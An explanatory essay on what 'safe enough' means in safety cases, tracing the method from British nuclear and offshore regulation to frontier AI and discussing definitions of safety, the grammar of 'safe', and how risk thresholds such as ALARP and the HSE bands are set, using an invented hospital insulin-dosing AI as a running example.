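# What "safe enough" means in AI safety cases, and how it differs from guaranteed safety

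## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one for their regulator, and the armed forces ask their suppliers for one. More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have adopted the idea for AI. Besides presenting evidence such as test reports, the writer has to explain why it justifies letting the system run.

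The basic vocabulary comes from engineering standards. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is always a hazard. Its risk depends on how likely the tank is to leak, how many people live downwind, whether an alarm would give them time to get away, and how badly the gas would injure anyone who stayed. Better valves and a louder siren reduce the risk, but not to zero. The risk that remains after all such measures are in place is called residual risk. The guide defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

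The most frequently cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK Ministry of Defence. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires a contractor to produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe" for one particular use and setting. Other definitions use "acceptably safe", including *safety case* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI. The extra adverb changes little, because the Ministry of Defence already defines "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm".

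The definitions differ more in what they count as harm. The ministry counts only harm to people, while ISO/IEC also include damage to property and the environment. An oil spill that hurts nobody is a harm only under the ISO/IEC definition, so a reader of any safety case should first check which harms it covers.

### From fixed rules to arguments

Governments used to deal with dangerous technology mainly by writing rules. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in the north of England and blocked the mine's only shaft. The accident killed 204 miners, and a new law then required every seam to have at least two ways out. A rule like that is easy to understand and check, but it covers only the hazard that prompted it. A mine owner could follow every rule without ever asking what else might go wrong.

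Britain's nuclear industry was the first to work differently. In 1957 a reactor that made plutonium at Windscale caught fire. The fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to an inspectorate for nuclear sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) dates the industry's adoption of safety cases to 1965, the year the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the law that confines reactors to licensed sites. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive, which by then ran the inspectorate, described the licensee as responsible for the safety of the plant. The licensee has to give the inspectors a written demonstration that the plant is safe, called the safety case, and update it as conditions change. The inspectors decide whether it is adequate.

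Other industries followed, usually after a disaster. A government committee under Lord Robens had argued in 1972 that the people who create a risk should be the ones to control it, and that regulators should set goals without prescribing methods. Offshore oil was still regulated under the older system in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to 167 deaths. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. The most recent addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

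These industries all had safety standards already. In the lecture slides *Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) complains that the standards were often prescriptive codes. An operator could claim safety by meeting the regulator's requirements, without anyone having to think through the whole system or explain that thinking to the regulator. Habli and colleagues add a practical reason for the change. The people who build and run a system usually know best how to make it safe, and rules are likely to lag behind fast-moving technology.

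It is harder to establish whether the change has made anyone safer. Habli and colleagues, who advocate the method, concede that industries adopted it because it looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, warned that a case which opens by calling the aircraft acceptably safe can lead its writers to assume what they are supposed to show. This seems to be a weakness of safety cases in general, since they all open with their conclusion.

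### The parts of a case

Early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a plant's design. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case had no good way to fit a computer system into a narrative, so they demanded an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion, a form that safety cases have kept.

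A safety case has a claim about the whole system at the top and narrower claims below it. If the narrower claims are all true, the top claim is true. The argument is the reasoning that connects each level to the next. The evidence is at the bottom, and includes test results, calculations, inspection records and failure rates. The scope sets the conditions under which the claims, argument and evidence hold.

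The waterworks managers might claim that the chlorine tank is acceptably safe for the neighbours because it will very rarely leak and because people will have time to leave if it does. A thousand pressure tests would support the first reason but not the second. Writing out the argument makes this gap obvious, whereas a reader could easily miss it in a folder of test reports. The scope of the case matters just as much. If the town builds a school beside the fence, the managers need a new case even though the tank hasn't changed.

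Besides a well-structured argument, the Ministry of Defence requires its contractors to supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument. They must also use engineering methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, and maintain the safety case throughout the contract.

### How the method reached AI

The first safety cases for AI dealt with systems that had one narrow job. Habli and colleagues describe a neural network on board a satellite that looks for wildfires in images and alerts the ground. Its engineers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or they might go to a fire that did not exist. To reduce the risk of missed fires, the engineers required the service to detect 95 per cent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest, locate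 each within 200 metres of its true position, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. They also capped false alarms at the rate of the existing alert service, which averaged 52 a month. The engineers could set such exact requirements because the system's purpose was clear.

Nobody can say the same of a general-purpose model, which millions of people may use in ways its developer never considered. Two papers in 2024 did much to extend the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer can make into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm (inability), that outside measures would prevent it from causing such harm (control), that it could cause harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have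 verified that it will not (deference).

The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), divides a case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the top claim, stated in a form that somebody can check. They have to concern outcomes, so it is not enough for a developer to report that the design follows a standard or that the testers used the best available techniques. The developer also bears the burden of proof, which means that a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

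Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is unable to cause such an event, because it crosses none of the red lines that experts have set for dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes the developer's own capability tests, a report from outsiders who tried to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a forecast of how much more capable it could become after release. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not suggest that such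 a case would be sound or sufficient, even for a near-term model.

Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to rules for frontier AI largely for long-standing reasons. The technology changes quickly, experts cannot yet say which precautions would reliably work, and most of the expertise is inside the companies. They acknowledge that rules are usually public and apply to everyone in the same way, whereas the review of a safety case depends on judgement, and a weak case will sometimes pass. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities, a problem central to later disputes over frontier safety cases.

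### An invented example

A much smaller system, invented here along with its numbers, makes it easier to see how the parts fit together. A hospital uses an AI to recommend insulin doses for patients with diabetes, based on their records and recent blood readings. Insulin lowers blood sugar. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over time, and too much can lower it so far that the patient loses consciousness or dies. Before a recommendation reaches a nurse, a small separate program blocks any dose above a fixed maximum of 20 units. This program uses no information about the patient.

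Engineers already build systems this way. Habli and colleagues describe a drone whose AI component keeps it stable in flight. A monitor limits the component's outputs so that a command for an unexpectedly violent change of direction never reaches the propellers. Such a monitor reduces the AI's contribution to the risk and may also reduce how much the engineers have to show about the AI itself.

The top of the hospital's safety case might run as follows:

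- Top claim: the dosing system is acceptably safe for adult patients on this hospital's general wards.
- Scope: the present version of the AI, with the block switched on and a nurse giving each dose. Children, intensive care and later versions are outside it.
- First supporting claim: the only serious way in which the system can harm a patient is through a wrong dose. Evidence: a hazard analysis by doctors, nurses and engineers.
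- Second supporting claim: no recommendation above 20 units reaches a nurse. Evidence: a check of the blocking program's code.
- Third supporting claim: among recommendations of 20 units or less, harmful errors are rarer than the hospital's threshold allows. Evidence: the AI's results on past patients' records, then a supervised trial on one ward.
- Argument: a wrong dose is either above 20 units, which the block prevents, or it is not, in which case it is rare enough. The risk from the system is therefore within the threshold.

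The hazard here is a wrong dose. The block removes only the risk from very large doses. It doesn't stop the AI from recommending 15 units for a patient who needs 4, or 4 units for a patient who needs 15. Errors like these make up the residual risk when the nurse doesn't catch them. The hospital uses records and a trial to argue that this risk is tolerable, but they cover only some patients.

Engineers often draw an outline like this one as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The current reference text is the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club. Each kind of element has its own symbol, and Astah's software manual, *Model Elements in GSN*, lists the main ones. A goal is a claim, a strategy describes how a goal follows from the goals beneath it, and a solution refers to a piece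 of evidence. There are also symbols for context, justifications and assumptions, which are statements the writer deliberately leaves unsupported. In the hospital's diagram, the top claim would be the top goal, the split into doses above and below 20 units would be a strategy, and the check of the code would be a solution. The hospital would also need to state an assumption missing from the outline, that nurses give only the doses that get past the block, so that a reviewer could check on the ward whether it is true.

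The top goal of that diagram contains the words "acceptably safe", but nothing beneath it rules out harm to a patient. According to the third supporting claim, some harmful errors will get through. Researchers in a programme called guaranteed safe AI want something stronger, either a proof or a proved bound on the chance of harm. The hospital offers neither for the system as a whole, but it is still making a real claim, because the claim could turn out to be false. What does "acceptably safe" mean, if not that harm is impossible?

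## Does "safe" mean no danger, or tolerable danger?

Dictionaries and engineering bodies give different answers. *What is safety?* (Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, 2025) quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which defines safety as "freedom from danger and risks". By that definition, the hospital's dosing system is unsafe, and so were the doctors who calculated doses before it, because they also made mistakes. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a lower standard. It defines safety as a state in which people have reduced the risks of flying to an acceptable level and keep them there, according to slides from the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen. The dosing system could meet a definition of this kind.

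The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argue in *Safety Is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that "safe" has both an absolute and a relative sense. Something is absolutely safe if it poses no risk, and relatively safe if its risk is low enough to tolerate. Confusion starts when a speaker means one sense and a listener understands the other, which can easily happen when a hospital tells a patient that a machine is safe.

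Nothing real can be absolutely safe from all danger, but absolute safety from a specified danger is easier to achieve. If a program that blocks doses above 20 units works correctly, and nurses give only the doses it allows, patients are absolutely safe from a dose above 20 units, though they could still receive a wrong dose within that limit. Similarly, a town can make a level crossing absolutely safe from trains by closing the line and removing the rails, but cars can still collide there.

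Relative safety needs a limit on risk. In 1976, William Lowrance proposed that a thing is safe if people judge its risks to be acceptable. But people accept risks for the sake of what they get in return. Most of us would call it an acceptable risk for a firefighter to enter a burning house to fetch a child, but nobody would call it safe. A hospital might also refuse a tiny extra risk because it brings no benefit, without thinking it unsafe. "Safe" seems to depend more on the size of the danger than "acceptable" does, so ISO/IEC and the Ministry of Defence stretch the everyday word a little when they define safety by what is tolerable.

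### Harm, probability and ignorance

If safety comes in degrees, the usual view is that risk determines the degree, so lower risk means greater safety. The Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, defines safety this way in its glossary. Möller, Hansson and Peterson object that safety depends on how much anyone knows about the severity and probability of a harm, as well as on the severity and probability themselves.

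Suppose engineers estimate that each of two bridges has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing in a given year, and that either collapse would kill the same number of people. The first bridge has a common design, and the engineers have forty years of inspection records for bridges like it. The second uses a new material. The engineers have only a computer model for it, and they would not be surprised if the true chance were ten times higher. Most people would rather cross the first bridge, and on the three philosophers' account it is safer. The philosophers also point out that engineers add an extra safety barrier even when they think it extremely unlikely that anyone will need it.

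Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief can resist this by including the ignorance in the number. If the engineers think the new bridge's true figure is equally likely to be one in a million or ten in a million, they should report the average, 5.5 in a million, and the new bridge is then simply riskier. The extra barrier needs no special explanation either, since engineers know that they make mistakes and that unlikely failures sometimes happen. But engineers who have never seen the material age may have no grounds for treating the two figures as equally likely, or for any other weighting.

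The risk researcher Terje Aven answered the three philosophers in 2009, arguing that whether safety is the opposite of risk depends on what one means by risk. If risk is only probability combined with severity, as in the ISO/IEC guide, the two bridges pose the same risk but differ in safety. If risk also includes uncertainty about what will happen, the new bridge is both riskier and less safe, and the two words are opposites again. Aven still held this view in 2014, according to Raheemy and colleagues. Both sides want to account for ignorance, so they disagree largely about which word should cover it. The choice still matters in practice, because a hospital that uses the ISO/IEC definition has to report separately how good its evidence is, or readers will treat a guess and a well-tested estimate as the same.

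Möller, Hansson and Peterson also separate objective safety, which depends on the actual danger, from subjective safety, which depends on what someone believes about the danger. A nervous person crossing a sound bridge is objectively safe but feels unsafe. In *Analysing Safety* (2005), Möller had already argued that objective safety is, strictly speaking, unattainable, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate made with incomplete knowledge. Möller instead proposes an intersubjective concept, roughly one based on the best judgement informed people can share.

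This seems to go too far. A bridge with a hidden crack was dangerous before anybody found the crack, and people who called it safe on the best available evidence were wrong. Möller's argument rules out certainty about the danger, but the danger exists whether or not anyone can be certain of it. Still, a regulator can only act on an estimate of the danger.

### How the adjective behaves

The linguists Rotstein and Winter approach the same question through grammar in *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* (2004), which studies pairs such as "clean" and "dirty", "healthy" and "sick", and "safe" and "dangerous". They call "dirty", "sick" and "dangerous" partial adjectives because they apply to anything with some dirt, illness or danger. "Clean", "healthy" and "safe" are total adjectives because they apply only when there is none.

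Rotstein and Winter treat danger as a scale that starts at zero. In the basic version of their theory, a thing is safe if its danger is zero. "Dangerous" can start to apply as soon as "safe" stops, or further up the scale.

The evidence for this comes from how people modify adjectives with words such as "almost", which describes things just short of the point where an adjective starts to apply. A thing can always fall just short of zero danger, so "almost safe" makes sense in any context. "Almost dangerous" usually sounds odd, because if "dangerous" starts where "safe" stops, there is no gap between them for it to describe. It becomes acceptable when the context allows a gap, as in Rotstein and Winter's example of a road with many bumps, which is certainly not safe but could be managed by a careful driver.

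"Slightly" refers to the low end of the range that an adjective covers, so a road can be slightly dangerous. But if "safe" covers only zero danger, there is no low end, and "slightly safe" sounds wrong.

Rotstein and Winter also note, following the linguist Yoon, that "the toys are dirty" is true even if only some of them are, while "the toys are clean" is true only if all of them are. This matters for any system that produces many outputs. By the same pattern, "the doses are safe" is true only if every dose is safe, so one harmful recommendation in 10,000 makes it false. "The dosing system is safe" is a claim about one thing, and the same error doesn't necessarily make it false.

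So far the grammar appears to favour the absolute reading, but what counts as zero depends on the context. Rotstein and Winter borrow an example from another linguist, Cruse, who pointed out that a knife clean enough for the kitchen might not be clean enough for surgery. In their own example, somebody getting dressed will count cloth as free of dirt if it has no visible spots, whereas a nurse who wants it for a bandage will insist that it be sterile. Similarly, a person who calls a footbridge safe is not denying that a large enough earthquake could bring it down, because in most places people don't consider earthquakes when they judge whether a footbridge is safe.

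Rotstein and Winter also loosen the theory by allowing a total adjective to cover a range. People will say that two towels are both clean but that the red one is cleaner, which could not be true if "clean" applied only at a single point. In their final version, the zero point marks where "completely clean" begins, and plain "clean" can begin somewhat short of it. Speakers are stricter with some total adjectives than with others. Many find "straight but not completely straight" odd but accept "closed but not completely closed". "Safe" is probably more like "closed". "Both bridges are safe, but the new one is safer" is ordinary English, and on the revised theory it can be true even if both bridges still pose some danger.

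*The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security* (Boholm, Möller and Hansson, 2016) also offers evidence from everyday usage. It examined the words and grammar around "risky", "safe" and "secure", and around the corresponding nouns. The examples came from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a large collection of texts, according to Max Boholm's thesis *Risk, language and discourse*. The paper found that people frequently use all three adjectives in the comparative, as in "safer", and concluded that this is evidence against treating them as all-or-nothing concepts.

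That conclusion follows only in part. The Grammarphobia blog post *Is “safer” more safe than “safe”?* (2011) points out that "safer" doesn't mean safer than safe. One person can be safer than another while both are in danger, just as one glass can be fuller than another when neither is full. Frequent comparatives show that safety has degrees, but this is consistent with the absolute reading, in which "safe" means free of danger. The sentence about the two safe bridges is better evidence because both bridges already count as safe. A count of comparatives doesn't separate sentences like that from sentences comparing people who are in danger.

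Boholm and colleagues also report that specialists mostly define risk as a quantity, but that numerical meanings are rare in everyday language. Someone who calls a bridge safe does not have one in a million or any other figure in mind, so no study of usage, however large, will find the number that a regulator needs.

People who work in safety don't agree on a definition that a safety case could borrow, either. Raheemy and colleagues asked 518 people, mainly in North America and about half of them safety professionals, "what is safety?" Only 2 per cent described it as the absence of harm, accidents or injuries. Another 24 per cent described it as preventing them, 21 per cent as being or feeling protected, 19 per cent as managing hazards and 12 per cent as managing risk. These answers don't divide neatly between the absolute and the relative reading. For instance, some of the people who spoke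 of managing risk wanted no risk to remain, while others wanted it as low as reasonably practicable. The respondents also chose to take part, and most had a professional interest in safety, so their answers are weak evidence of how a patient or a pedestrian understands the word.

### What "enough" adds

A child can be tall enough to reach a shelf without being tall, because "enough" replaces the usual standard for "tall" with whatever the purpose requires. In general, a thing is safe enough to do X if it is at least as safe as X requires.

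The rule also holds for total adjectives. A wall can be dry enough to paint while still slightly damp, and a plank can be straight enough for a bookshelf without being perfectly straight. "Enough" only requires a property that comes in degrees, and "safer" and "almost safe" show that safety does. So "safe enough" does not imply "safe" in the absolute sense.

This makes the dispute between the two readings matter much less. If an old bridge has a weight limit of three tonnes, someone who thinks "safe" means no danger will refuse to call it safe at all, while someone who thinks it means tolerable danger may call it safe for cars. They can still agree that it is safe enough for a car to cross but not for a 40-tonne lorry. To do so, they need to agree on how likely the bridge is to fail under each load and how likely is too likely, but not on what "safe" means by itself.

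The purpose is part of the claim, so "the bridge is safe enough" is incomplete until the listener knows what for. In the hospital's safety case, the scope states the purpose. The same rate of errors might not be good enough in intensive care, where patients are less able to withstand an error. But a good purpose doesn't by itself make something safe enough. A fire chief can sensibly say that a house was not safe enough to enter and that the crew were right to go in anyway.

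Calling the dosing system safe still differs from calling it safe enough, as becomes clear when the hospital states the residual risk. "The system is safe, but it will seriously harm one patient in 100,000" sounds close to a contradiction. If the hospital replaces "safe" with "safe enough for the general wards", the statement is grim but consistent.

A possible reason is that the zero point moves. Somebody who calls something "safe" treats any leftover danger as not worth counting, as a cook does with the bacteria on a clean knife. Once another person names the danger and puts a number on it, it counts, and the zero point shifts. Rotstein and Winter offer a similar hypothesis about shirts. If somebody remarks that the red shirt is dirtier than the blue one, the blue shirt no longer passes as clean. Extending this to "safe" is a conjecture, but it would explain how an assurance with a tiny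 probability attached can alarm the person it was meant to calm. "Safe enough" is easier to defend once the danger is named, because the speaker has not denied that there is one.

"Acceptably safe" works in the same way. A defence contractor may find "acceptably" redundant, but a patient reads it as an admission that some danger remains.

The word "enough" doesn't specify how safe a system must be. For the child and the shelf, the height of the shelf sets the requirement, and anyone with a tape measure can check it. Similarly, a bridge is strong enough for a lorry if it holds the lorry's weight. Nothing comparable determines how rare harm from a dosing system must be. The meaning of "enough" doesn't determine whether the hospital's limit should be one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations or one in a million. Usage also leaves open whether degrees of safety make sense only by contrast with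 a guarantee, since even the linguists' scale has a zero at one end. The hospital can't wait for an answer to that question before it switches the system on. Somebody has to pick a limit, and the patients who bear the risk may not pick the same one as the managers.

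## Who decides how safe is safe enough, and how

Regulators, courts and researchers have mostly set the limit on acceptable risk in one of four ways. They choose a number, ask whether a further precaution would be worth its cost, compare the new system with whatever it replaces, or find out how much risk people accept. The hospital could apply all four to its dosing system and get different answers.

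### A numerical limit

The best-known British limits on risk come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks by a person's chance of dying from them in a year. A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever its benefits. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually require further reductions. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits if it has been assessed and reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

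To use these bands, the hospital has to convert the system's error rate into a patient's yearly risk of death. Suppose a typical patient has one stay a year and receives 20 recommendations, and that one harmful error in 50 is fatal. If the system makes one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations, the patient's yearly chance of dying from such an error is 1 in 25,000, which is in the middle band. If it makes one in a million, the chance is 1 in 2.5 million, which is broadly acceptable. The hospital could defend either error rate as its limit, but with the higher one it would have to keep looking for improvements.

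The bands describe the risk to one person, so the answer depends on the person. Somebody admitted five times a year faces a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit for the public. The bands also don't account for how many people are exposed. If the hospital treats 5,000 typical patients a year, it should expect one death every five years. If 200 such hospitals buy the system, they should expect 40 deaths a year in total, although no patient's risk has changed.

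The Executive has a separate limit for large accidents, and regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A faulty update that reached every hospital ward on the same night might count as such an accident, but separate deaths in different hospitals would not.

A numerical limit has the great advantage that everyone can know it before the evidence comes in, but someone still has to choose it. The Executive chose 1 in 1,000 because that was about the highest risk that British workers ordinarily accepted, so the figure rests on a judgement that existing practice in dangerous jobs was just about tolerable.

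### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule for the middle band is older than the numbers. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to keep people safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

The courts take the meaning of "reasonably practicable" from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk in place only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and the owner must show that it is.

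The word "grossly" makes the Edwards test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a pharmacist's check would halve the hospital's expected deaths, from one every five years to one every ten, and would cost £300,000 a year. If the hospital values preventing a death at £2 million, roughly the figure British government departments use, the check is worth £200,000 a year. An ordinary comparison would reject it. Under the Edwards test the hospital would probably have to pay, since a cost one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. But it could refuse to post a doctor at every bedside for £5 million a year, because that is more than twelve times the value of preventing all the expected deaths.

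Nobody has settled where the line falls between those two cases. The Health and Safety Executive declines to set a single ratio of costs to benefits for every case. In the 1980s, nuclear inspectors suggested to a public inquiry that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and between two and ten times for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk.

Under this test, the level of risk that counts as "safe enough" depends on which precautions are available and what they cost. Two hospitals could run identical systems with identical risks, and only one might pass, because the other had a cheap precaution available and didn't take it. An unchanged system can also stop being safe enough when the price of a precaution falls. If every improvement were ruinously expensive, a very dangerous system could pass this test, so the Executive combines the test with an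 upper limit on risk.

The European Commission challenged the British wording, "so far as is reasonably practicable", arguing that it fell short of a European directive that required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in June 2007, so British law could continue to require employers to take reasonable precautions rather than guarantee safety.

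### Comparison with what the system replaces

A hospital that doesn't want to put a monetary value on a life can ask whether the new system is at least as safe as the old one. French railway engineers use a similar principle, *globalement au moins aussi bon*, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as an equivalent existing one.

Suppose the hospital's doctors used to make five harmful errors in 10,000 doses, and the AI makes one. The AI easily passes a test of overall safety, but it could still be more dangerous for some patients. Patients with kidney disease clear insulin more slowly and often need smaller doses. If they receive a tenth of the recommendations and suffer all of the AI's harmful errors, their rate is ten in 10,000, twice what it was under the doctors. The AI would then make the hospital's patients safer as a group while putting those with kidney disease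 at greater risk, and comparing overall error rates isn't enough to decide whether that is fair.

The result also depends on how good the old system was. A mediocre AI looks good compared with careless doctors, and the hospital might have done better than either by giving its doctors a cheap alarm for unusual doses.

The only obvious predecessors of a general-purpose model are often earlier models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes some use of that comparison. Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators access to a model after release, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. Under comparisons like this, the accepted level of risk can rise over time if each model is slightly riskier than the last and then serves as the reference for the next.

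### What people accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour. He compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits in money. For the same benefit, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The accepted risk also rose roughly as the cube of the benefit.

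It isn't clear how the hospital should apply Starr's result. Its patients agreed to treatment, but they did not choose the dosing software, and many were too unwell to look for alternatives. Under Starr's result, the acceptable risk is 1,000 times greater if the hospital classifies their choice as voluntary than if it doesn't.

A deeper problem with the method is that behaviour shows what people find acceptable only if they know the risk and have a decent alternative. The miners at Hartley Colliery worked in a pit with one shaft, but that doesn't mean they thought one shaft was enough.

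In a 1978 paper, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from a League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. Participants also judged how much safer each would have to become, or how much riskier it could be, to be acceptable. They generally thought the current risks were too high. The current risks they perceived bore little relation to the perceived benefits, but the level of risk they called acceptable rose with the benefits.

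This supports Starr's idea that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but not the assumption that they accept the risks they already live with. The sample was small and came from one civic organisation, so its numbers don't show what hospital patients want. The hospital could run its own survey, but it would then have to decide whether the average answer should apply to a patient who wanted a stricter limit, who may well be the one with kidney disease.

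### Is the threshold a matter of fact?

Each method relies at some point on a judgement about what matters, such as the value of a life or whose opinion counts. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, class all such judgements, including the choice of threshold, as normative, meaning that they concern what ought to be the case. They treat whether a system meets the threshold as a descriptive question about how things are.

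Kaas and Habli give the example of a lift whose steel cables are 100 times stronger than the load requires. An engineer may call the lift safe enough on that basis, while someone else may object that the cables should be 1,000 times stronger. The two can agree on how strong the cables are and still disagree on how strong they should be. According to Kaas and Habli, people make the value judgements when they set the requirements and the threshold, so "the normative work has already been done" by the time anyone claims that a system is safe enough.

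Suppose the hospital has set the dosing system's threshold at one harmful error in 10,000 recommendations, and a trial of 30,000 recommendations produces none. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, about one such trial in twenty would still produce no harmful errors by chance. Two reviewers accept the threshold, the trial and this calculation, but disagree about whether one in twenty is low enough. One thinks it is, while the other wants the chance to be no more than one in a hundred and votes to reject.

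Kaas and Habli anticipate a case like this in a footnote. They accept that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient, and that this can make facts and values hard to separate in practice, but they maintain that the two are conceptually distinct. They also count a demand for further tests as normative. On their account, the hospital had made only part of its value judgement, because it had said how rare errors must be but not how strong the evidence must be. If it had fixed both beforehand, the reviewers could have disagreed only about the calculations.

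That deals with these two reviewers, but no hospital can settle every such question in advance. Somebody has to decide whether a patient who felt shaky for ten minutes suffered a harmful error, and whether results from one ward apply to the others. The second question has a factual answer, but the reviewers have to vote before anyone knows it, and a reviewer who fears overdoses more than delays will reasonably give the system less benefit of the doubt.

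The same thing happens in tests of frontier models. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested the dangerous capabilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test could mean that the model could not do the task or that it could but declined. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing one. That choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and it affects the figure that OpenAI compares with its threshold.

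Kaas and Habli seem right about the claim itself, since the dosing system harms patients at some rate that doesn't depend on what anybody values. But they are too quick to conclude that the normative work ends once the threshold is set. People still make value judgements as they measure and review. Their distinction still matters for who should decide, because engineers know more than patients about how often the system fails, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

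### When the harm is extinction

The methods described so far assume that even the worst harm has a limited size. Some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, and some people regard that loss as unlimited because it would also prevent every future generation from existing.

The usual way to combine probability with severity is to multiply them. A 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths comes to an expected 0.01 deaths a year. If the severity is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so a rule that caps expected harm would permit only a probability of exactly zero. In practice it would permit no option, because a pandemic or an asteroid could cause extinction even if nobody built AI. The rule also could not rank the options, because they would all have infinite expected harm.

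One reply is that the severity is finite if we count only the deaths of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so the multiplication works. To keep expected deaths at the 0.01 a year in the industrial example, the yearly chance of extinction would have to be below 1 in 800 billion. That threshold isn't usable, because our species is only about 300,000 years old and it is hard to imagine what tests could show that a new technology was that safe. Counting future people would make the threshold even lower.

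Another reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. This may be reasonable when the risk is one's own death, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction means an expected 800,000 deaths among people now alive, which seems too many to ignore.

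A more promising approach is to compare probabilities and leave severity out. If building a system and not building it both carry some chance of extinction, the developer chooses the option with the lower chance. This gives an answer even if extinction is infinitely bad, but it lets the tiniest reduction in that chance outweigh any other benefit or harm. It also gives an easy excuse to a company that believes a more reckless rival will otherwise build the system first, because the company can justify a very large risk as the smaller of the two.

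Another option is to limit the probability directly, as the Health and Safety Executive does for accidents that kill 50 people. The Executive's limit for individual members of the public would already rule out a yearly chance of extinction above 1 in 10,000, because extinction would kill everyone. Few people would think that strict enough, so extinction needs its own limit. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched instead sets a single limit for all events that kill 1,000 or more people, so it treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as extinction.

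A limit on extinction risk would also have to cover all developers together. If each of 100 models carried a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, the most the Executive normally tolerates for a worker in a dangerous job.

Limiting the probability of extinction directly seems the best of these replies, but it gives up on calculating what the limit should be. Somebody has to state what chance of extinction is tolerable, on behalf of people who mostly have not been asked.

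### Who sets the threshold for frontier AI

In late 2026, AI developers mostly decide for themselves how safe is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) list setting an acceptable level of risk as an ordinary step in safety engineering, along with identifying and controlling hazards. They complain that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model and pay too little attention to how the developer built it. Timing matters for risk thresholds too, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the test results can pick one that the model meets.

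The large developers publish limits in advance, in documents they call safety frameworks. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a comparison of companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in force in November 2025. These frameworks mostly set limits on capabilities, so a model that can do a specified dangerous thing requires stronger safeguards.

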